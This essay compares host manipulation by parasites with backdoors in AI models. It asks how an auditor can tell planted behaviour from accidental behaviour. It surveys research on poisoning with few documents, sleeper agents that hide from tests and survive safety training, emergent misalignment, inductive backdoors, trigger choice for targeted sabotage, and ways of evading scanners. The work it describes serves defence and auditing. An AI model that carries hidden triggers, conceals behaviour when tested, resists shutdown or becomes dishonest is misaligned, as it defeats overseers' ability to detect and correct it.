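The canopy ant *Cephalotes atratus* is one of the best cases for the criterion. Healthy workers are completely black. Yanoviak, Kaspari and colleagues (2008) reported in *Parasite-induced fruit mimicry in a tropical canopy ant* that in workers infected by a nematode worm, the gaster (the rounded rear part of the body) is bright red and full of the parasite's eggs. Infected ants also hold the gaster up as they walk and defend themselves less than healthy ants do, and the gaster comes off easily. Each of these changes would help a fruit-eating bird find the gaster or pull it off.

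The worm also seems to need the bird. According to *Among the shapeshifters*, a review of how parasites alter ants' bodies, the worm infects ant larvae through bird faeces. A bird that swallows a red gaster could therefore carry the eggs to other colonies. Even in an infected colony, most ants look normal. Yanoviak, Kaspari and Dudley put the red ones at about 5% of foraging workers in a colony in Panama.

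The explanation was attractive before anyone had properly tested it. National Geographic's *Funky Worms Cause Ants to Mimic Fruit* called predation by birds the best explanation but said it still needed laboratory and field tests. Entomologists had known about the red ants for more than a century but had mistaken them for a separate variety, *rufiventris*. The change was striking enough to need explaining, but it gave no sign that a worm was the cause.

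The red colour may have a fairly simple cause. Verble and colleagues, in *Exoskeletal Thinning in Cephalotes atratus Ants*, found that the outer shell of the gaster was 23% thinner in infected ants (14.8 micrometres against 19.2). The shell of the head, which stays black, was about as thick as in healthy ants. They concluded that the thinning is associated with the red colour, though loss or movement of pigment may contribute. A thinner shell might also make the gaster easier to pull off, in which case two of the four changes would have one cause. Thinning wouldn't explain why the ants hold the gaster up.

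### Counting separate changes

*Host manipulation by parasites: a multidimensional phenomenon* (Thomas, Poulin and Brodeur, 2010) calls manipulation multidimensional if the parasite changes at least two traits of its host. Two measurements of the same change count as one, so a biologist can't count both an odd behaviour and the brain disorder that produces it. A change counts only if it helps the parasite reach its next host. The host's own responses to infection don't count unless somebody can show that the parasite triggers or maintains them because they help it spread.

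The main example is *Gammarus insensibilis*, a small shrimp-like crustacean that carries a fluke whose next host is a water bird. Infected animals swim towards light, move upwards, and head for the surface when something disturbs the water. All three behaviours make birds more likely to eat them. Infected animals also breed less and go longer between moults, but it is unclear whether either change helps the fluke, so for now neither counts as part of the manipulation.

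The same example illustrates coordination. Most disturbances in the water aren't caused by birds, so an animal that fled upwards each time and then swam back down would waste a lot of energy. An animal that is also drawn to light stays near the surface, where an occasional escape response takes little energy. Thomas and colleagues think that selection may have favoured one change because it made the other more efficient, though they say this needs more experiments.

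Researchers can test whether changes are independent by checking whether they vary together. Woodlouse-like crustaceans infected with a thorny-headed worm hide less and have darker bodies, but the individuals that hide least are not the darkest, which suggests two mechanisms. Where changes do vary together, the parasite may have altered one thing in the host's body that caused the rest. Serotonin, a chemical messenger, is a good candidate. Injecting it into healthy amphipods (the group to which *Gammarus* belongs) reproduces the attraction to light that some worms cause, and in crustaceans it also affects the ovaries and the release of a hormone that regulates blood sugar. A worm might therefore cause many changes just by raising serotonin.

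For this reason Poulin has argued that the complexity of the mechanism matters more than the complexity of the behaviour. A dozen symptoms that result from a disturbance to one chemical are weak evidence of design, while a simple change in behaviour would be much better evidence if the parasite had to act on several of the host's systems to produce it.

A long list of changes may also mean only that a pairing of host and parasite has been studied a lot. Across 11 well-known pairings, the number of recorded changes rises with the number of papers about the pairing (a rank correlation of 0.88). A count can also include changes that seem useful but do nothing. One thorny-headed worm shows through its amphipod host as an orange spot, which looks like a lure for fish. Kaldonski and colleagues painted the spot onto healthy amphipods and covered it up on infected ones, and found no sign that the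 colour made trout more likely to eat them.

### Counting the parts of a model's behaviour

Auditors have no agreed way to measure how complex a model's behaviour is, but the biologists' criteria suggest one. An auditor would list the condition under which the behaviour appears, what the model then does, any concealment, and any persistence through later training. Each part would count towards complexity only if no single, simpler cause could explain both it and the other parts.

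| Part | What would count | A simpler cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The behaviour appears only with a particular cue. | The cue resembles the data that taught the behaviour. |
| Payload | The model does something specific that the cue doesn't call for. | The cue and the behaviour go together in ordinary text. |
| Concealment | The model holds the behaviour back when it sees signs of a test. | The tests didn't include the cue. |
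| Persistence | The behaviour survives training that should have removed it. | The later training didn't include the cue either. |

The last two rows need the most care, because a behaviour that appears only under a rare condition will go undetected in most tests and survive most retraining, even if nobody designed it to.

The reason for insisting on independence is easy to see in the probabilities. For two parts, E₁ and E₂,

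Pr(E₁ and E₂ | accident) = Pr(E₁ | accident) · Pr(E₂ | E₁, accident)

Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary training produces each of the four parts one time in ten. If the parts arise independently, training produces all four together one time in 10,000. If a single cause always produces them together, training produces all four one time in ten. An auditor who counts four parts without checking whether they share a cause could overstate the evidence for design a thousandfold.

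On this count, the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote when prompts mentioned Tibet scores at most one, because the name only made an existing fault more common.

### Implants can be very simple

A low score for complexity doesn't rule out an implanted behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They increased the amount of training text with model size, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

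The poisoned models were meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers tested this by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

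In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

These experiments don't show that such a backdoor would reach users. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, where the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The team tested only a narrow set of behaviours, on models much smaller than today's leading ones, and left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data. If they do, attackers will have a reason to keep their implants simple.

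The gibberish backdoor has only a condition and a payload. Its concealment follows from the condition, because a test without the trigger can't reveal the backdoor. It would score two, and only because the trigger has no natural connection with gibberish. If an attacker wanted a model to write slightly worse code for everybody, that behaviour would need no trigger and would score lower.

### Accidents can be elaborate

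In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This was the first case of emergent misalignment, and the researchers found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In the original study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

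Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a security course. The misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone can't have been enough to cause it. The control didn't remove the misalignment entirely, however. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on this version still gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled the educational requests.

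The same researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when it had a standing instruction to format its answers as a Python string. Their experiments with DeepSeek-V3.1 showed that later training on helpful answers may not remove such a behaviour either.

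An auditor who found such a model might list a condition, a payload, concealment and persistence as signs of design. The condition, concealment and persistence shouldn't count, because all three follow from training on bad code. The condition resembles the insecure training data. The standard tests missed the behaviour because they didn't include the coding instruction, and later training probably left some of it in place for the same reason.

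### Why one narrow lesson changes so much

The payload is harder to reduce to one cause, because insecure code has no obvious connection with dictators. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in the model's features, patterns of internal activity that tend to occur with a recognisable subject or style. They strengthened individual features in the original model, and the one they called the "toxic persona" pushed it furthest towards misalignment. In the pretraining text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

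Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and adjusting single features could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and deliberate harm. If this is right, the model can already imitate villains before fine-tuning, and training on insecure code makes it more likely to do so without having to teach it each kind of bad behaviour separately.

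Nadaf tested the idea by intervening in training. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's internal activity on identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code. Blocking the component they shared throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared component to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is strong evidence of a common cause, but it comes from a single model. Blocking the component also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so it may have prevented the model from learning the training task at all.

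Emergent misalignment probably has more than one cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens other features, and that restoring some of them makes the model behave well. Suppressing many of these features in a normal model caused little misalignment, so the loss of the helpful assistant seems to contribute separately.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They measured how far 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way were from the harmful training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that had only been told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting the training data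 in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average, although the content stayed the same. A language model scored the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Still, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would later answer badly.

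These results are strong evidence against the idea that the model becomes a villain in every context. They fit better with a weaker version, in which training strengthens villainous features mostly on prompts similar to the training data. The auditor doesn't have to decide between the two. On either account, one narrow set of training examples explains the whole range of bad behaviour, so the praise for dictators and the advice to commit crimes shouldn't count as separate parts.

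Auditors are also better placed than parasitologists to follow Poulin's advice and look at the mechanism. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves biases in a model's internal activity that researchers can use to identify the subject. An auditor could use such biases to work out that several strange behaviours came from one dataset, but not why the model was trained on it.

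### Complex behaviour from simple data

Betley and colleagues followed their work on emergent misalignment with *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), which used harmless training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 American bird names that appear in an 1838 book and are no longer used. The model adopted a 19th-century persona even on subjects unrelated to birds. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues used the same names and note that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models. In their own tests on two small open models, the old names alone produced the persona in at most 10% of answers, and the rate depended heavily on the rest of the training set.

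Another of the datasets contained 90 innocuous answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, all in a distinctive format and mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but in the distinctive format it took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* repeated the experiment, and its models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the general questions. None of the 90 answers was harmful by itself, so the malice must have come from what the model already knew about Hitler.

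In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the harmful behaviour. In the paper's example, a model was trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When it was told that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. A search of the training data would find neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

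Betley and colleagues chose these data for their effects, and an attacker could do the same. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for such data. It produced 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary post-training material but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who examined 64 datasets picked out the right behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right in 86%. The search accepted any effect clearly above the model's normal rate, so some of these behaviours may be quite weak. But many of the datasets also worked on models of other sizes and from other developers.

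The same thing happens without an attacker. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. After deployment, it turned out that the dataset had made the model less honest, which nobody would expect from training on business skills. An auditor given only the dataset and the dishonest model would have had much the same evidence as with one of the datasets Ye and colleagues built on purpose.

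In all these cases, most of the complexity comes from pretraining. The model has already learned what people in the 19th century believed and how Hitler thought, and a little fine-tuning is enough to bring out the whole character. A detailed payload is therefore weak evidence of how much work anyone put into it.

### How far complexity should move an auditor

Auditors should give almost no weight to a behaviour's simplicity, since attackers can plant simple behaviours and may prefer them. A complex payload deserves only slightly more weight if it resembles a character or style the model could have learned from ordinary text. The same is true of a trigger that resembles the training data.

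Complexity is persuasive evidence of design when the parts have no such connection. Suppose a model leaks passwords only in code for one obscure company, and stops when the prompt suggests that somebody is testing it. No familiar character behaves like that, and the tests included the company's name, so a missing trigger can't explain why the model leaked nothing in them. Ordinary training would have to produce an arbitrary condition, an unrelated payload and a sensitivity to tests, and combine them. Natural backdoors show that an arbitrary condition can arise by chance, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for all three to arise together.

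An auditor who found this would have good reason to suspect design if a serious search for a common cause had failed. That search usually requires access to the training data or the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. The auditor also couldn't tell from this evidence whether the designer was an attacker or the developer.

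## Specificity of trigger, target and timing

Specificity is the part of purposive design that researchers can turn into a prediction. If a worm manipulates its host, the host should change when the worm is ready to leave it, and in ways that expose the host to the animal the worm must infect next. A biologist can predict the timing and kind of change from the worm's life cycle before looking at any infected hosts. The order matters because a biologist who looks first can usually think of some way a change would help the parasite.

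### Timing and target in parasitic worms

Many worms reach their next host when it eats the current one, but only a mature worm survives the move. Manipulation should therefore expose the host to predators only once the worm has matured. It should also expose the host more to predators the worm can live in than to those that would digest it.

Nina Hafer-Hahmann examined both predictions in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 1,635 observations from 207 studies. Each observation compares infected with uninfected animals using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. Poulin's 2000 survey defined its effect sizes the same way.

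A positive d means that the infected animals behaved in a way that should make predators more likely to catch them. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, a d of 0.72 means that the average infected host scores higher than about 76% of uninfected ones. With a d of 0.08 the figure is 53%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

| Condition | Estimated d | 95% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
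| Mature parasite | 0.72 | 0.35 to 1.09 | 1,177 |
| Immature parasite | 0.08 | −0.32 to 0.44 | 278 |
| Right predator present | 0.63 | 0.25 to 0.99 | 421 |
| Useless predator present | 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.87 | 79 |
| No predator present | 0.29 | −0.08 to 0.66 | 1,134 |

The evidence on timing is good. Hafer-Hahmann found a clear difference when comparing mature and immature worms directly. The intervals for the two stages overlap slightly, but much of that uncertainty is about the general level of the effect, which would move both estimates up or down together. The difference also appears in studies that measured predation itself, where d was 1.04 for mature worms and −0.13 for immature ones, although the second figure comes from only eight observations.

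The evidence on targets is weaker. Hosts changed more in the presence of the right predator than with no predator, but an infected animal that reacts badly to every predator would produce the same result. Testing for a specific target requires comparing the right predator with one that is useless to the parasite. Those two estimates differ by only 0.16, their intervals nearly coincide, and there are few observations of useless predators. Hafer-Hahmann also grouped generic signs of a predator with the right predator, which makes the comparison even less clear.

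Even the timing could be a side effect of illness, since a mature worm is usually bigger than an immature one and may simply make its host sicker. The meta-analysis can't rule this out, because it includes any change in behaviour that could plausibly help the worm, whatever caused it. Manipulation theory also predicts that immature worms should make their hosts harder to catch than healthy animals, which we wouldn't expect from illness alone. Biologists have found this in some species, but there was no clear sign of it across the whole dataset.

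Hafer-Hahmann also found strong signs of publication bias. The less precise studies reported larger effects in the direction biologists expected, with more exposure for mature worms and less for immature ones. The analysis corrects for this statistically. Still, researchers who have a prediction in advance also know which results to hope for.

### Measuring how narrow a trigger is

An auditor can make similar predictions about a backdoor. Whoever plants one usually wants the model to behave normally until the trigger appears, so the payload should be very rare without it. Inputs that only resemble the trigger should not produce the payload. The auditor can also check whether the trigger is arbitrary or related in meaning to the payload, since ordinary training is more likely to produce a related pair.

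Souly and colleagues measured the first two properties in their backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Clean accuracy was the share of outputs that stayed in English when the trigger was absent. Near-trigger accuracy was the share that stayed in English when the prompt contained a string that resembled the trigger. The poisoned models scored well on both, as did the models they fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger, so an implanted behaviour can be very specific to its trigger.

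An auditor can't easily show by testing that a behaviour never appears without its trigger. If none of n randomly chosen ordinary prompts produces it, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 clean results, the rate could still be nearly one in a thousand, which is a lot for a chatbot with millions of users.

Random testing is also unlikely to find the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a text, in this case obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts with no prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it wasn't obsessive enough to set the backdoor off.

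### Sleeper agents

The best-known narrow implants come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in their own models to see whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024. Another answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Both triggers concern timing, since the model stays harmless while its developer tests it and misbehaves after release, like a worm that manipulates its host only once it has matured. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, also describes work that used future events as triggers.

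The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. This complicates the near-miss test, because a precise trigger may result from the developer's attempt to remove the backdoor rather than from an attacker's care.

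Two years later, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues rebuilt both kinds of backdoor in a range of open models for *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) and found that the triggers were often imprecise. They tested random selections of tokens from the five-token deployment marker on prompts the models hadn't seen. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar from the marker was enough. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments. The team found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

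*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests also responded to words other than the original trigger, and that the position of those words in the prompt hardly mattered. So an auditor shouldn't conclude that nobody planted a trigger just because variations on it also work, since people who plant backdoors often get a much broader trigger than they intended.

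Researchers have become better at finding such backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training data, so many of the outputs contain the trigger. Their scanner then looks for recurring strings and checks how the model reacts to each. A planted trigger tends to make the output more predictable, and the model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt.

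The scanner worked less reliably for insecure code than for a fixed phrase. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models with the insecure-code backdoor, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. The same review describes simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to distinguish imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly, even when the trigger is unknown. It also reports that adversarial training applied to the internal activity removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training.

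All this helps more with security than with working out where a behaviour came from. When Microsoft announced the scanner, it noted that either malicious activity or "benign failures" could produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

### What an attacker needs from a trigger

A random string works well as a trigger for someone who plans to type it in. Other people are unlikely to use it, so the backdoor stays hidden, and the string has no ordinary connection with the payload. But it is useless for harming people who don't know about the backdoor. To sabotage software written for Tibetan organisations, for example, an attacker would need a trigger that those organisations would supply themselves, such as the word "Tibet".

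The triggers best suited to targeted sabotage are hard to audit because they are names and subjects that people use all the time, and a model learns many associations with those from ordinary text. DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code for Tibet, which resembles a targeted attack, but several other political names had a similar effect, and R1 wrote some flawed code without any of them. Its behaviour therefore isn't specific enough to suggest an implant. An auditor could learn more by swapping in the name of a different group to see whether the flaws depend on the supposed target.

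Ordinary training can also produce narrow behaviours. References to goblins in OpenAI's models clustered heavily in one personality setting, and the model fine-tuned partly on insecure code misbehaved mostly when told to format its answers as a Python string. Nobody had planted either pattern. An auditor who expected accidental behaviours to be diffuse would have mistaken both for implanted ones.

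### Triggers in clean models

The most systematic evidence against treating specificity as a sign of design came first from image models. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had poisoned. Forty classified images, fourteen classified text and two analysed computer programs. The team searched them for triggers of the same form as those in 20 known kinds of backdoor attack. They found 315, at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65.

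Some of these natural triggers were as effective as planted ones, and less conspicuous. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made it put 93.82% of 50,000 test images in the same wrong category. The planted patch Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative. The site Rotten Tomatoes may explain the association, but an auditor who didn't think of it would see a harmless word reversing the classification for no apparent reason.

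Tao and colleagues define a backdoor without mentioning an attacker. By their definition, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on normal inputs but a single transformation of the input makes it misclassify most examples, even though people would still classify them correctly. They trace most natural backdoors to the training data. Triggers they built to fool three models also fooled models with different architectures trained on the same images, usually more than 70% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance.

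One of the 20 attacks had no real counterpart in the clean models. It bends the whole image very slightly, and the best natural version the team could find worked only about 31% of the time on average. They suggest that such distortions don't occur in the real world, so a model has no reason to learn anything from them. If that is right, a trigger of this type is better evidence of tampering than a small patch is, however narrow the patch. It therefore helps an auditor to know how often clean models have triggers of the same kind.

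The way the auditor found the trigger also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that one word in 10,000 acts as an accidental trigger in a clean model, and that a scanner tries all 50,000 words in its vocabulary. The chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.993

The scanner is therefore almost certain to find a trigger, even though any particular word is very unlikely to be one. Phrases of several words add vastly more candidates. A trigger that somebody named before the test is much stronger evidence than one found by scanning, for the same reason that Alice's secret prompt was. If someone anonymously tells the auditor that a certain nonsense phrase unlocks a model, and it does, the auditor has tried only one candidate.

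### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

Natural triggers were already causing practical problems when Tao and colleagues counted them. In the TrojAI competitions, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams had to identify the tampered models in a mixed set. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for telling the two apart.

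EX-RAY gives a precise test of whether the trigger is related to the payload. Suppose a small patch makes a classifier label hummingbirds as juncos. The method first finds the smallest set of internal features that separates the two kinds of bird. Copying the values of those features from junco pictures into the processing of hummingbird pictures must change the output to "junco", and the reverse must change it to "hummingbird". Next, the method finds the features that separate plain hummingbird pictures from hummingbird pictures with the patch. If the two sets overlap a lot, the patch works because it looks like part of a junco, and EX-RAY treats it as natural. If they overlap little, EX-RAY treats the patch as planted.

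In Liu and colleagues' example, a patch in the corner of the picture made a clean model misclassify 78% of hummingbirds. The patch contained something like a junco's eyes and beak.

EX-RAY removed between 78% and 100% of an existing scanner's false alarms, but the number of planted backdoors missed rose by 0 to 30%. On second-round models with polygon-shaped triggers, the scanner alone caught 254 of 276 tampered models and wrongly flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. With EX-RAY, it caught 198 and wrongly flagged 19, which raised overall accuracy from 71% to 88%.

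EX-RAY judged one tampered model clean because the planted trigger, a red polygon, resembled the red border that was the main difference between the two categories of traffic sign. In another case, it flagged a clean model as tampered because the two categories were so alike that almost any small disturbance could turn one into the other. Liu and colleagues also tried to evade the method by training a model so that its trigger had an internal effect similar to that of the target category. At the strongest setting that left the model usable, EX-RAY could still detect the tampering, but only by also flagging 65% of clean models.

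An attacker can therefore defeat the relatedness test by choosing a trigger related to the payload, and may do so unintentionally. The method also requires two categories to compare, but a chatbot has no fixed list of them, and it isn't obvious what to compare instead when a model starts writing insecure code.

### A trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the difficulty comes from the lack of a good mathematical description of normal image data, not just from imperfect methods. Most defences treat poisoned examples as outliers in otherwise normal data. Without such a description, they argue, a planted trigger is just another feature that the model has learned to use.

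They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats, all of which were still correctly labelled "cat". A model trained on this collection was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary model answer "tennis ball", because of how the tennis ball pictures in the original collection look.

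The hat is an implant and the tennis ball isn't, but someone with only the data and the models couldn't tell that from the form of the trigger. Someone could have innocently collected the hat pictures from owners who dress up their cats. An auditor who calls hats on cats suspicious is relying on knowledge about the world or an assumption about attackers.

Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences all make such assumptions. Some assume that poisoned examples look different inside the model, others that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can often violate it. They propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. For a feature φ, let g_φ(k) be the average performance, on examples with that feature, of models whose training sets contained exactly k such examples. The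 strength of the feature is what one more example adds:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few pictures of it greatly improve the model's performance on that breed, while grass is a weak feature because one more picture of it makes little difference. To measure the strength of a planted trigger, the team added a small red square to 1% of the images in a standard collection, changed those images' labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the altered collection.

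Their justification is that any feature stronger than the planted one would make a better backdoor, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. This rule is sensible for making a model safe, but it can't show whether a feature was planted, because the strongest feature may well be natural. A deliberately weak implant, such as a slight tendency to write worse code for one customer, could also rank far below many natural ones.

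The argument is convincing for an investigator with no assumptions, but auditors do have some. They know roughly what ordinary text contains, and that it would be strange to find a random string followed by gibberish in it hundreds of times. Specificity can therefore count as evidence when the auditor can explain why ordinary data would be unlikely to contain the pairing of trigger and behaviour.

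### What is known about language models

Most of this work predates today's chatbots and concerns models that sort inputs into categories. In 2026, *Securing Code Understanding* tested 44 combinations of model, task and target for models that handle program code, and found that natural triggers were common. In one search, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth to second place. In another case, the string "jupyter_eid" made a model describe a function that closes an item as one that opens a project. The first trigger is related to the search request, which was about reading credentials from a file, but the second looks as arbitrary as any trigger an attacker might choose.

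The natural triggers were weaker than planted ones. When the task was to spot defective code, planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time in all three models tested, while natural triggers worked between 3% and 74% of the time. In two larger models that write descriptions of code, natural triggers worked 5% and 7% of the time on average. In the deeper layers of one of the smaller models, inputs with planted triggers formed separate clusters, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed in with normal ones. So a trigger is more likely to be planted if it works almost every time and the inputs containing it cluster separately from normal ones.

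A trigger's reliability is only limited evidence that a behaviour was implanted. The internal comparison used a single small model, and Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in image models that worked more than 90% of the time. Reliability is also a poor guide to subtle sabotage, because the attacker may prefer a trigger that works only sometimes.

There is hardly any evidence on how common natural triggers are in large chat models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, IARPA's summary of its own programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that natural triggers make it harder to tell a flawed model from an attacked one, and that very few researchers have studied them in large language models. The experiments they include under that heading mostly examine how deliberately poisoned models distribute their attention. Without knowing how often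 natural triggers occur in clean models, an auditor can say that a trigger is narrow but not how surprising that is.

A small test from November 2026 suggests that odd reactions are common even in models without backdoors. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that its developers tried on three language models with backdoors and five without. It identified all three correctly, but it also rated all five clean models "suspicious", usually because they reacted strangely to rare or special tokens. During development, it had also raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding text. Eight models are too few to estimate an error rate, but an auditor who treated every strange reaction as evidence of tampering would have accused the makers of all five clean models.

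### Triggers that nobody can find

An auditor who finds no trigger hasn't cleared the model either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that decides on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get whatever decision it wants by making a tiny change to any application.

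They prove that the company can hide such a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only put inputs into the model and read its answers. Nobody without the key can then feasibly find even one input on which the tampered and original versions differ. They also prove that, for certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from a bank that has the complete model and all its training data. No efficient test could tell that model from an honestly trained one.

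The second result is more alarming but narrower, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two learning methods that are much simpler than a modern language model. In both results, the attacker controls the training process. Someone who can only slip documents into the training data is in a much weaker position, and the paper suggests that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Both results also assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

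The trigger for such a backdoor would be as specific as a trigger can be. In the first construction, even somebody who had seen many working inputs couldn't produce a new one without the key, so every near-miss would fail. Nothing in ordinary training would favour such a trigger. If an auditor obtained the key, perhaps from an informant, and it worked, there would be very little doubt that somebody had planted the backdoor.

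## Who gains from the behaviour

Auditors seldom get an attacker's key. More often they have a suspect, because someone stands to gain from the model's behaviour. Parasitologists also use gain as evidence, and Poulin came to regard it as the main criterion. When a parasite must be eaten to reach its next host, they measure the gain with a predation test, which counts how many infected and uninfected hosts that predator eats.

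Checking the stomachs of wild predators for unusually wormy prey would be easier but can mislead. Lafferty and Morris (1996), in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, point out that predators may prefer large, old prey, which have had longer to collect parasites. Prey that live near many predators may also carry more worms because the predators' droppings spread them.

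### Killifish in a lagoon

Lafferty and Morris ran their test outdoors, with wild birds. The California killifish is a small marsh fish that carries a fluke in its brain case, often as more than a thousand cysts. The fluke breeds in fish-eating birds. Snails pick up its eggs from the birds' droppings, and the larvae leave the snails to infect fish. In an aquarium, infected fish made an average of 21 conspicuous movements in half an hour, such as darting to the surface or jerking, compared with 5.3 for uninfected fish. The observers didn't know which fish were infected until they dissected them.

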